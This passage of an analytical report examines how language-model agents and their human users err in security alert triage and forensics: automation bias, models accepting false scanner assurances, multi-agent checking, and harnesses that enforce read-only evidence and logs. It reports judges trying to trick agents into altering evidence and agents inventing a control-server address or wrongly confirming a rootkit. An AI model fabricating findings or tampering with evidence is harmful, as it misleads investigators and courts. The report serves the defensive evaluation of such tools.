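A vendor chooses the tasks, and it has an obvious reason to choose ones that its tool does well. That doesn't make the results false. Microsoft published the tasks on which Copilot failed to help, and the phishing trial contains the best evidence against its own product. The Alliance says that Dropzone, one of its corporate members, had no influence on the content. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the Copilot trial an unblinded vendor self-evaluation that nobody has independently replicated. "Unblinded" means that participants knew whether they had the tool, and people who know they are testing something new may try harder. Only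 the phishing trial partly addressed this, with a group that didn't know an AI had sorted its queue.

The gap in the second column of results is more serious than the conflicts of interest. A trial in which the tool is nearly always right can measure how much people gain from good advice, but not how much they lose when the advice is bad. Error rates may also be higher in live work than in a vendor's test. Even the phishing trial's planted errors came from only a handful of emails, none of which an attacker had written to fool the agent.

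The evidence is also ageing. The Copilot trials tested an assistant built on GPT-4, and the reverse-engineering study mostly used models from 2024. *From Hype to ROI*, published in October 2026, still takes its lower estimate of the time language models save in security work, 22%, from the 2023–24 Copilot trial. A security team that used that estimate to budget for Claude Fable or GPT-6 would be relying on measurements of a model several generations older.

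## When do investigators accept a model's wrong answer?

When the agent in Bono's phishing trial wrongly classified an attack as harmless, analysts who saw its verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the attack as unaided analysts. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Few security experiments have measured it, and most of those are small, so some of the evidence must come from medicine and other fields.

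### Errors of commission and omission

Researchers studied automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models existed. An error of commission means acting on bad advice from a tool, as when a model mistakes the wholesaler's nightly backup for a theft and an analyst shuts the server down. An error of omission means missing a problem because the tool didn't flag it, as when the model lists three infected laptops and the analyst never looks at the backup server, which is also infected.

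A wrong verdict of "harmless" has features of both. The analyst follows explicit bad advice, but the result is an attack that nobody pursues.

The usual explanation for why investigators accept a model's wrong answer is limited attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the older research attributed both complacency about automation and uncritical acceptance of its advice to how people divide their attention. An analyst with forty alerts will tend to spend less time on those the tool seems to have dealt with.

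### When a model's help raises the error rate

A simple formula shows when this matters. Let m be the share of cases that the model gets wrong, a the chance that the final answer is wrong when the model is wrong, and r the chance that the final answer is wrong when the model is right. Then:

assisted error = m × a + (1 − m) × r

Suppose the wholesaler's analysts get 20% of cases wrong without help. With a model, they are wrong in 80% of the cases where the model is wrong (a = 0.8) and in 2% of the cases where it is right (r = 0.02). If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the assisted error is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 9.8%, about half the unaided rate. If it is wrong 40% of the time, the assisted error is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.02, or 33.2%, and the analysts would do better without it. The model stops helping when its error rate reaches (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.8 − 0.02), or about 23%.

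When an agent closes alerts that nobody reviews, a is 1 for those alerts, because nobody is there to catch the mistake.

The 80% and 2% are made up, but Bono measured both quantities. In the rows on phishing emails, the model's error rate is the share of attacks it calls harmless. In the row on harmless emails, the error rate is the share the model calls malicious.

| Situation | a | r | Unaided error | Break-even error rate for the model |
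|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80% | 2% | 20% | 23% |
| Phishing emails, analysts read everything | 46% | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| Phishing emails, analysts read only what the agent flags | 100% | 12% | 18% | 7% |
| Harmless emails, analysts read everything | 54% | 14% | 35% | 53% |

In Microsoft's own measurements, the agent missed about 20% of phishing emails. That rate is slightly above the break-even point if analysts read everything and far above it if they read only the flagged emails. With m = 0.2, a = 1 and r = 0.12, the formula gives a miss rate of 29.6%, which matches the 30% of phishing emails that analysts missed when working with such an agent. On harmless emails, the agent could be wrong half the time and still reduce false alarms. The agent can therefore save a team a lot of wasted work without helping it catch attacks.

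These break-even points are rough. Each of the 56 analysts who saw the agent's verdicts received only one attack with a false all-clear, so the 46% is based on 56 judgments, and the true rate could plausibly be from 33% to 59%. Over that range alone, the 18% in the second row would vary from 13% to 29%.

The formula also treats a as fixed, but people probably check less as a tool improves. If a vendor cut its model's error rate from 10% to 6%, but analysts checked less and a rose from 46% to 90%, the share of all cases in which they accepted a wrong answer would rise from 4.6% to 5.4%.

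### Following the odds into a mistake

Some of the deference in Bono's trial was reasonable. Bono told the analysts that the agent's verdicts of "harmless" were right about 95% of the time. Part of their pay depended on a score that gave four points for recognising a phishing email and one for recognising a harmless email. To maximise that score, an analyst should call an email malicious once the probability that it is malicious passes 20%. Phishing emails made up 20% of the queue, so without the agent, any evidence of phishing was enough to justify calling an email malicious. When the agent had cleared the email, the probability started at about 5%, and the analyst needed evidence almost five times as strong. Even an analyst who judged the odds perfectly would have missed some attacks because of the agent.

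The planted false warnings had no clear effect, perhaps because a warning gives the analyst something specific to check, such as a suspicious link, while a false all-clear does not.

### Students and other non-experts

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (2025), Pekaric, Zech and Mattson compared two focus groups of master's students with cybersecurity backgrounds. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model. The tasks were based on topics from a well-known entry-level security exam.

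The assisted students did better on the easy tasks. When asked whether a legitimate message was phishing, 88% of them answered correctly, compared with 18% of the unaided students. These percentages match seven of eight students and two of 11, so two assisted students probably skipped the question. The assisted students also ranked six passwords by strength more accurately, although the answer key's ranking of two random-looking strings of equal length is debatable.

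On a hard task, students had to match four defences to four threats. Assisted students made some better matches than unaided students, but they often recommended redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against long-term spying and attacks through unknown flaws, where it offers little protection. Several assisted students also gave wrong answers to a later question whose correct answer was sharing threat intelligence.

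This is weak evidence of automation bias, because Pekaric and colleagues did not plant wrong advice, and the students could have misunderstood good advice. The two groups' average ages also differed by more than four years. The study's suggestion that more resilient people make better use of models has even less support, because the assisted students' resilience scores barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30.

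The assisted students also gave more similar answers, which matters when one person reviews another's work. Suppose two analysts judge the same case, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong in 4% of cases. If both use the model from the example, which is wrong 10% of the time, each analyst's error rate falls to 9.8%, but both are wrong in 6.4% of cases because they often follow the same bad answer. A second reader who uses the same model therefore catches fewer errors than the individual error rates suggest.

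A larger study, *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), had 34 people judge emails with help from Llama 2 and 24 people judge network traffic with help from GPT-4. None was a professional security analyst. The models' help reduced false alarms on the emails and misses on the traffic. People tended to accept confident answers whether or not the answers were right.

The prompts may partly explain the direction of the gains. Tariq and colleagues told the email assistant to be cautious, and told the traffic assistant to treat every event as malicious unless convincingly proven otherwise. They also told both to stick to their own analysis, because more agreeable versions had swayed participants in pilot tests. Practice could also explain some of the improvement, since each person judged only two traffic samples alone and then two with GPT-4.

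### Explanations, tone and first impressions

A common proposal is to have the model explain its verdict so that the analyst can check it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind.

| Explanation shown with the AI's recommendation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported mental workload (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading it |
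|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual (what would have changed the verdict) | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid (confidence bar with optional reasoning) | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

Written reasoning was the fastest to read, but novices sometimes accepted it without question. Counterfactuals, such as a note that an alert would rank lower if the sender's address weren't on a list of known threats, took more effort and led to better decisions. They may work because they point to a fact the analyst can check.

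Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, had no group without AI, so the study can't show whether any of the four was better than working unaided. It also doesn't report separate results for the alerts on which the AI was wrong, so it gives no value for *a*. Four alerts per person wouldn't normally produce differences this statistically strong, unless the alerts were so clear-cut that nearly everyone answered each one the same way.

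Outside security, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested ways of checking answers that an AI had extracted from documents. People who saw matching passages from the source worked faster than those with the full document and reached similar quality. People who saw a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer were also quick, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes, especially with long answers. A model's explanation gives people more advice to evaluate instead of evidence from the source. For the wholesaler's analyst, the log entry itself would be more useful than a model's explanation of it.

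Early experience with a tool may also affect how much people trust it. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), people triaged a series of simulated alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Those who saw it succeed early on came to accept almost everything it recommended, while those who saw it make early mistakes kept overriding it even after it improved. People were also more likely to accept a recommendation when it was worded assertively.

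The result is plausible but poorly documented. Malamas and Koutras do not give the number of participants when they describe their method. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same system behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with their comparison between people who encountered early errors and people who didn't. The two groups may have differed only in whether they noticed the errors.

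### Evidence from medicine and other fields

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice moved the expert's estimate across an important threshold of 25%. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

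The experiment's automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560) can't be compared directly with Bono's 46%, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in a fifth of the assessments, the experts would have abandoned a correct answer in 38 of those 112, or 34%.

Following wrong advice doesn't always make the result worse. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. On the questions it got wrong, they were still no less accurate than people without help, because most people would have failed those questions anyway. In Bono's trial, by contrast, unaided analysts caught most of the attacks that the agent wrongly cleared, so the wrong advice did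 make results worse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they already had a favourable view of AI. In an investigation, disputing the model's verdict on an alert can mean another half-hour of searching, while closing the alert takes one click.

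These results may exaggerate the problem among professionals. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence or none. However, Bono's participants were professional analysts doing a realistic task for performance pay, and the false all-clears still had a large effect.

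Errors of omission are harder to study, because researchers have to measure how people respond when a tool reports nothing. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested something similar in a medical experiment where an AI withheld uncertain predictions. This reduced the harm from bad advice overall but increased false negatives. Some participants may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

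### What practitioners fear and report

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including SOC analysts, engineers and managers, at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews, above invented facts, mainly because it could let a real attack through. One security chief said they had gone from chasing false alarms with older tools to missing attacks.

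A few interviewees admitted that they don't always check a model's output. They blamed inexperience, habit, time pressure, exhaustion, wrong answers that sound coherent, and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when a machine shares the decision. One manager expected people to gradually stop reviewing a tool that has been working well, until the model is making decisions that nobody officially handed over to it. Some interviewees said that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although the usual view is that models help juniors most.

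The interviews are good evidence of what worries practitioners, but not of how often those problems occur. Thurner and colleagues asked every interviewee to rate over-reliance as one of five risks, which may have made it more prominent. Most interviewees had volunteered for a study about language models, and few had seen one make decisions in a live SOC.

ISC2 (2026), which certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work, and 89% said they had experienced AI recommendations that led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. This implies that wrong advice often gets past whatever checks exist, but the figure counts someone who saw one such case in several years the same as someone who sees one every week. The question also covered all kinds of AI and security work.

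The ISC2 survey is more informative about the work of checking AI output. Over the past year, 65% of respondents had spent more time deciding whether to trust AI recommendations, and 63% had spent more time reviewing AI output. Half said their organisation holds the human decision-maker responsible when AI advice goes wrong, while 18% said responsibility was ambiguous or had no clear owner. ISC2 sells certificates of human skill, so it has an interest in concluding that such skill remains essential.

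### Ignoring a tool that is right

People also reject good advice, which raises r in the formula. When the model is usually right, r matters far more than a. In the example with a model that is wrong 10% of the time, raising a from 80% to 90% increases the assisted error from 9.8% to 10.8%. Raising r by the same ten points, from 2% to 12%, increases it to 18.8%, which removes nearly all the benefit of having the model.

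In two experiments outside security, people rejected correct advice from an AI more often than they followed wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found this pattern both in cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who followed wrong advice in 3.9% of cases, and in members of the public, who followed it in 9.0%. The cadets' training seems to have protected them against bad advice without making them more willing to accept good advice.

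*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams in a live trivia contest, each with two AI teammates. Teams failed to replace their own wrong answer with the AI's correct one 3.9% of the time, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion 1.7% of the time. When one of the AI teammates agreed with the team's wrong answer, the rate of failing to adopt the correct answer rose to 64.5%. An analyst who asks several models and stops at the first one that agrees runs the same risk.

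In a working SOC, it can be hard to tell which kind of error has occurred. Banstola and colleagues found seven tickets that their agent called malicious and the university's analysts closed as harmless. The agent was clearly wrong on only one, where it mistook a reference link about a password-stealing program for evidence about the machine. On the other six, the analysts may have known something the agent didn't, or they may have dismissed a correct warning. No analyst found an attack on a ticket the agent had called harmless, which could mean either that the agent never cleared a real attack or that nobody noticed when it did.

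Frequent false alarms are a well-known reason people ignore warnings. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95% and cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms common. Most of the people interviewed by Thurner and colleagues supported having language models lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to a person. One analyst pointed out that a wrongly locked account is easy to unlock the next day. But the more false alarms there are, the more readily analysts may dismiss the real warnings among them.

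### Models accept wrong reassurance too

An investigating agent also takes advice from scanners and detection rules. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how language models respond when a scanner's report is wrong, though the models were auditing code rather than investigating incidents. Each model received a function from a real program, taken from before or after a security fix, along with notes from a static analyser, which examines code without running it. The model then had to say whether the function was vulnerable.

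Some of the notes falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The model could have disproved either kind by reading the code it had been given. The study covered 11 model configurations, all from Chinese companies, and 16,572 audits.

The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same lines. Detection rates fell by 19 percentage points for both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used for its forensic work. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%.

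The difference seems to come from whether the model checks the note. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it separately to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. The model could therefore usually disprove an assurance, but it usually did not do so unless asked to check. A claim that something is missing prompts a search for it, while a claim that it is present ends the search. Bono's analysts showed a similar pattern, though the odds also justified some of their trust.

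Liu and Gao tried eight ways of making deepseek-chat more careful:

| Change to the procedure | Change in detection when assurances were false (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | +18 at first, but +7 on new functions, which could be chance |
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11, which could be chance |
| Remove all assurances | No gain, and 10 points lost when the notes were true |
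| Print the line of code that each note cites | No gain |
| Check each claim in a separate step and withhold the refuted ones | +6 |
| Check each claim in a separate step and list the refuted ones as contradicted | +13, and +12 on new functions |
| Give a verdict before seeing the notes, then reconsider | +5 |
| Combine the early verdict with the separate check | +6 |

The separate check that listed refuted claims was the only remedy that still helped on new functions. For a second model, qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and could have been due to chance. Rewriting the instructions produced an 18-point gain on 83 functions, but most of it disappeared on the next set, so gains from tuning prompts on a few dozen cases may not carry over to new ones.

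Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave small, freely downloadable models the verdicts of four detection programs on recorded network connections. When all four programs worked properly, the models were right at least 97% of the time. When Zhang made one program report wrong results, accuracy fell to between 50% and 72%, mostly because the models passed cases to a person instead of deciding. They rarely adopted the wrong answer. With three programs reporting wrong results, accuracy was 13% or less, and the models repeated the false verdict about half the time.

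The models also abstained when the detectors were working but disagreed. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 63% of these connections, although a simple statistical rule for combining the detectors' verdicts was right at least 99% of the time. In a SOC, analysts would have to review the cases the model left undecided.

Zhang restored accuracy to between 84% and 88%, even with three corrupted detectors, by comparing each connection with known examples of attacks and normal traffic. The comparison used data that the corrupted tools couldn't alter. But the comparison alone, without a language model, classified every test connection correctly, which is unlikely with traffic messier than this laboratory dataset. When Zhang made the comparison unreliable, its errors carried over into the system's verdicts.

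## Which ways of using a model reduce errors?

The most dependable remedy Liu and Gao found for false reassurance was to have the model check each claim in a separate step. Tsegai and colleagues' triage system, AIDA, applies a similar check to a whole verdict. One agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. They designed AIDA after studying five weaker approaches in ALERT-BENCH. On the same 1,247 alerts, with the same GPT-4.1 model and search tools, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%), while Direct-Prompt, the best of the five, missed 91 (40.4%). However, the challenge and the final decision seem to have contributed nothing to the drop in misses.

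### How AIDA reaches a verdict

AIDA's agents share a log and can add entries to it but not delete any. The first agent, the Strategist, reads the alert and asks for searches. Ordinary software runs each search and notes whether it returned records, returned nothing or failed to run. The Strategist is instructed to treat an empty result as inconclusive unless other evidence points to a harmless explanation. After at most five searches, it must write a verdict with a confidence figure and references to the log entries that support it.

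The Adversary then receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, so that it doesn't follow the same reasoning itself. It checks whether the record supports each claim. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that a particular piece is missing, but it can't search for anything itself.

The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection against the record. It can escalate only if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. It can close the alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing. If the record meets neither requirement, the Judge lists the missing information and sends the case back for another round, but it must decide in the third round.

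In one case, a user logged in to the company's mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist was 95% confident that this was an attack, because the logins were too close together for a person. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins and none from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

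### Which part of AIDA did the work

The Judge reversed 31 of the Strategist's 1,247 verdicts, each time correctly dismissing a false alarm. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed, and with GPT-4.1 it never requested a second round. So the Strategist's own verdicts contained the same seven misses as the final ones, while the Judge cut false alarms from about 43 to about 12.

Better searching is the most likely reason for the drop in misses. Only 10 of AIDA's 225 attack investigations included a search that returned nothing, compared with 97 to 208 for each of the five approaches. AIDA also made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, while the five approaches made about the same number before either decision.

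Tsegai and colleagues tested the parts separately on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack:

| Version | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, without the Judge | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge, without the Adversary | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| Full system | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

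(The counts follow from the published precision and recall.)

Removing the Judge left the final decision to the Adversary, and false alarms rose from one to nine. This was the only change to the full system with a statistically significant effect on the F1 score. An agent instructed to find fault probably shouldn't make the final decision. The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens, so a team that can accept a few more false alarms might reasonably use only the Strategist.

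The 3.1% miss rate also combines uneven results. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from scans of the company's website, but only one of the other five. It missed all three alerts from a scan for open services and one of the two from the intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, and three of the seven misses had log lines identical to harmless ones. But nearly all the attack alerts AIDA caught came from website scans, and Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted its instructions on 170 other alerts from the same campaign. On a second set of logs with a different attack, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

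AIDA sent 18.4% of the alerts to people, more than any of the five approaches, mostly because it found more of the attacks. If only 10 alerts in 1,000 came from real attacks, the same error rates would give about 10 correct escalations and 12 false alarms, so almost half of the escalations would be real. That share was under 4% for Amazon's agent. AIDA would probably raise more false alarms on the suspicious-looking cases in SIR-Bench, because the harmless alerts in ALERT-BENCH are mostly ordinary logins.

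Nobody has yet tested AIDA with analysts, which Tsegai and colleagues leave to future work. Such a test matters because an analyst may accept a verdict more readily when it comes with a challenge and a ruling. The request for another round, which should protect against hasty closures, also had mixed results with the weaker models that did use it. GPT-OSS 120B corrected seven verdicts this way and made no correct ones wrong, while Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 and made 33 correct ones wrong.

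### Rules enforced in code

AIDA relies on instructions, which a model may not follow. Find Evil!, a competition that SANS ran from April to June 2026, focused instead on rules that the surrounding software enforces. Each entry was a harness for an agent that examines compromised machines. According to SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026), 123 entries reached the judging stage, and 90 practising incident responders did 1,775 evaluations, about 14 per entry. They ran the agents on case data and tried to trick them into altering evidence. Before SANS named the winners in August, judges also reran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen.

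Code can prevent a model from changing the evidence, while a prompt can only tell it not to. The typical harness opens the evidence read-only and gives the model a fixed list of tools instead of a command line. It also logs every action, and each log entry contains a hash of the previous entry so that later edits to the log can be detected.

The winning harnesses also reject any finding that doesn't point to a real file, line or other artifact. CyberSleuth once made up the internet address of a malware control server, and this rule would presumably have rejected that finding.

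The judges particularly liked agents that disproved their own conclusions. TRUDI, which came second, received a briefing containing planted signs of an attack. It searched for them, found nothing and rejected the briefing. Protocol SIFT++, which came fifth, has a second agent that reruns the tools to challenge the first agent's findings. In one case it withdrew a rootkit finding that the system had already confirmed (a rootkit is a program that hides an intruder's presence).

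TRUDI succeeded by treating an empty search as proof that a claim was false. This worked because the briefing was wrong, but the same reasoning led the ALERT-BENCH agents to dismiss real attacks. A briefing that mixed planted signs with real ones that are hard to find would be a better test.

Requiring agents to cite real artifacts stops them from citing a file that doesn't exist, but they can still misread a file that does. The agent that mistook an Apache server for a Cisco firewall had genuine server replies to cite, and Protocol SIFT++ had "confirmed" its rootkit from genuine evidence. SANS Institute's conclusion that the entries' safeguards left fabrication "effectively ruled out" is therefore too strong. The institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* lists five questions for buyers of such agents, including whether the agent can prove a finding or merely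 cites it confidently. It reports that real submissions had failed on each of the five, so some evidently couldn't prove their findings.

A rule about what an agent may record also cannot prevent the agent from overlooking evidence. One judge ran Mulder, the winner, on a test disk image, and it identified 119 of 143 signs of compromise. If the 24 it missed included the intruder's means of regaining access, a report containing only true findings would still leave the company exposed.

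The competition compared entries only with each other, not with the same model working without a harness or with an unaided specialist, so its results don't measure how many errors the harnesses prevent. SANS is also an interested party, since it organised the competition and is adding the top two agents to its free forensic workstation. Its two accounts differ on how long a person would need for an investigation that an early prototype finished in 14 minutes. One gives a day and the other a week or more.

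### Limits on what the model may do alone

A harness can also restrict which decisions the model makes. In the later experiment by Canale, a fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close the others only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. In the three simulated periods in which the model missed no attacks, 102 of the 127 detected attacks would have reached analysts whatever the model answered. Gemini 4 still cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. The confidence requirement alone stopped the model from closing alerts for four attacks, but it added 2.5 false alarms a day.

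Better filtering of alerts before they reached the model helped more. In one simulated period, analysts receiving alerts through the same Gemini 4 model saw 37% of the attacks when a simple filter supplied the model and 67% when a better one did, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases. The better filter detected 113 of 128 attacks of the kinds Canale had tuned it on, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other kinds. Restricting the model cannot help with attacks that the filter misses.

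Attackers write some of the evidence a model reads and can use it to sway the model's verdict, so a limit that doesn't depend on the model's judgment is useful even when that judgment is usually good.

Canale also simulated what would happen if the model's verdicts triggered containment. The automatic policy isolated a person's account or a machine as soon as the model classified an alert as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts the model classified as harmless and passed the rest to a person. Under the manual policy, a person reviewed every alert.

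| Policy | Attacks contained (of 73) | Median time to contain | Reviews by people per day | Automatic isolations per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | None |
| The model's verdict decides | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 16, of which 2 hit harmless activity |

The automatic policy was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks, probably in large part because the model closed alerts about the others. The two median times also describe different sets of attacks. If the model acted on the most obvious ones, people might have contained those quickly as well, so the gap of about 20 minutes probably overstates the time saved on any one attack. The human reviewers are simulated too. Canale gives them a delay based on working hours but describes no mistakes, which real reviewers would make.

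Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced wrongful isolations only from 2 in 16 to 1.3 in 14, so the model was sometimes very confident and wrong. Canale gives the example of an engineer who loses access while dealing with an incident. The ratio of wrongful isolations to real attacks would be far worse in a real company, because the simulated one has 200 people and suffers about 49 attacks a day. With one attack a month and the same harmless activity, two wrongful isolations a day would mean about 60 for every real attack.

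Canale concludes that automatic action suits only the few cases where the model is confident and a mistake would do little damage. At the wholesaler, this might include the clerk's laptop but not the file server that the warehouse depends on. A mixed policy, which Canale didn't simulate, could isolate machines when the model gives a confident warning and leave every other alert to a person, including those the model calls harmless. The response to attacks the model recognises would still be fast, and people could still catch the others, but they would have to do about 60 of the 76 daily reviews.

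### Measures aimed at the analyst

One proposal for reducing automation bias is for analysts to reach their own verdict before they see the model's. Suppose the analyst is wrong in 20% of cases, the model in 10%, and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong in 2% of cases, and they disagree in 26%. If the analyst always sided with the model, the final error rate would be 10%, compared with 9.8% in the earlier example, where analysts saw the model's verdict from the start. Deciding first therefore helps only if analysts resolve disagreements better than they would by always siding with the model.

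The pathology experiment gives reason to doubt that people make fewer errors if they decide before seeing the model's answer. Its medical experts gave their own estimates first, and when the AI's advice changed their conclusions, it still changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Those experts were not security staff, and Bono's trial can't show whether deciding first helps security analysts, because its phishing analysts saw the agent's verdicts from the start. Deciding first also takes as long as working without the model, so it might suit a decision to shut down a server better than sorting through a hundred alerts a day.

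Another proposal is to show analysts what the model's confidence implies, given the cost of each kind of mistake. If an alert has a probability *p* of being a real attack, closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalating is cheaper when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

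If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert should go to an investigator when its probability of being harmful is above 1/11, or about 9%. An alert that the model rates as 85% likely to be harmless should therefore be investigated, although most people would close it at that rating. The 20% threshold in Bono's trial follows from the same formula.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated such a display using two conventional classifiers, not language models, on a public set of network records. For one classifier, replacing the ordinary 50% threshold with the cost-based one cut misses from 27,400 to 77 but raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. The simulated analysts always obeyed the threshold, so the result shows the effect of lowering it but not whether people would follow the display. Chowdhury and Tanvir have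 planned a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners but have not yet run it.

The threshold also depends heavily on how much worse a missed attack is assumed to be than an unnecessary investigation. If an investigation takes 45 minutes, a ratio of ten to one treats a missed attack as equal to seven and a half hours of work, which is far too little for an intruder with an administrator's password. At 1,000 to one, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, and the team would have to escalate nearly everything. A team with a fixed number of hours would probably do better to rank its alerts and work down the list.

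Any such display also needs an accurate confidence figure. Canale measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a model that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25. Two Google models scored 0.25 and 0.18. A small model that Canale had trained for triage gave a confidence of 0.9 on every alert, so a threshold of 0.9 did not hold back any alerts. Rajhans tested a plain confidence bar on security analysts and students. It led to the fewest correct decisions of the displays in that study, but none of those displays showed costs.

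Teams can also check a sample of the alerts that the model closes. Many respondents to Kohgadai's survey already spot-check verdicts, but the survey doesn't measure how many errors this catches. A random sample finds few missed attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose Direct-Prompt handles 1,000 alerts, 10 of them from real attacks, and closes about 993, including four of those 10. Rechecking 100 of the closed alerts would take about 75 hours and have roughly a one-in-three chance of finding any of the four.

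Analysts could improve those odds by rechecking closures that are more likely to be wrong. Across the five approaches in ALERT-BENCH, about 18% of the closures made after every search came back empty were mistakes, against roughly 9% of the others. A harness can pick out these cases automatically because it logs what every search returned. But the team should also recheck some closures at random, because a sample of suspicious cases can't show the tool's overall miss rate.

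### What forensic proof demands

If the wholesaler's case ends in court, the other side will try to show that the investigators got it wrong. Forensic investigators have long prepared for such challenges, and their habits also catch a model's mistakes.

The original evidence has to stay intact, so a specialist works on a copy of the clerk's disk. The specialist calculates a hash, a short code derived from the contents, for both the original and the copy. Changing a single character would change the hash, so matching hashes show that nobody has altered the evidence. The Find Evil! harnesses also protect the evidence by giving the agent read-only access. During testing, Protocol SIFT++ refused all 14 attempts to make it damage the evidence, and the hash stayed the same.

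Each finding also has to be traceable to a particular file, disk position or log entry so that a reader can look at it, and another specialist who repeats the steps should get the same result. Repeating results is harder with language models because they can answer the same question differently on different days. In Canale's tests, one Google model gave identical verdicts when it judged 169 alerts a second time, but the newer Gemini 4 sometimes gave different ones, even on the setting meant to minimise variation.

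A good log avoids most of this difficulty. If the harness has recorded the command that found the scheduled task on the clerk's laptop, the other side's specialist can run the same command on a copy of the disk. It then matters little why the model chose that command, or whether it would choose it again. But the log doesn't establish that the model interpreted the output correctly, and rerunning the model may not reveal a mistake, because it can misread the evidence the same way each time. The log also doesn't show what the model would have found in the places it didn't look.

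Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied, even when the expert relied on an AI tool. The rule doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A Tier 1 analyst at the wholesaler could likewise testify to an agent's conclusion about who broke in without being able to explain how the agent reached it.

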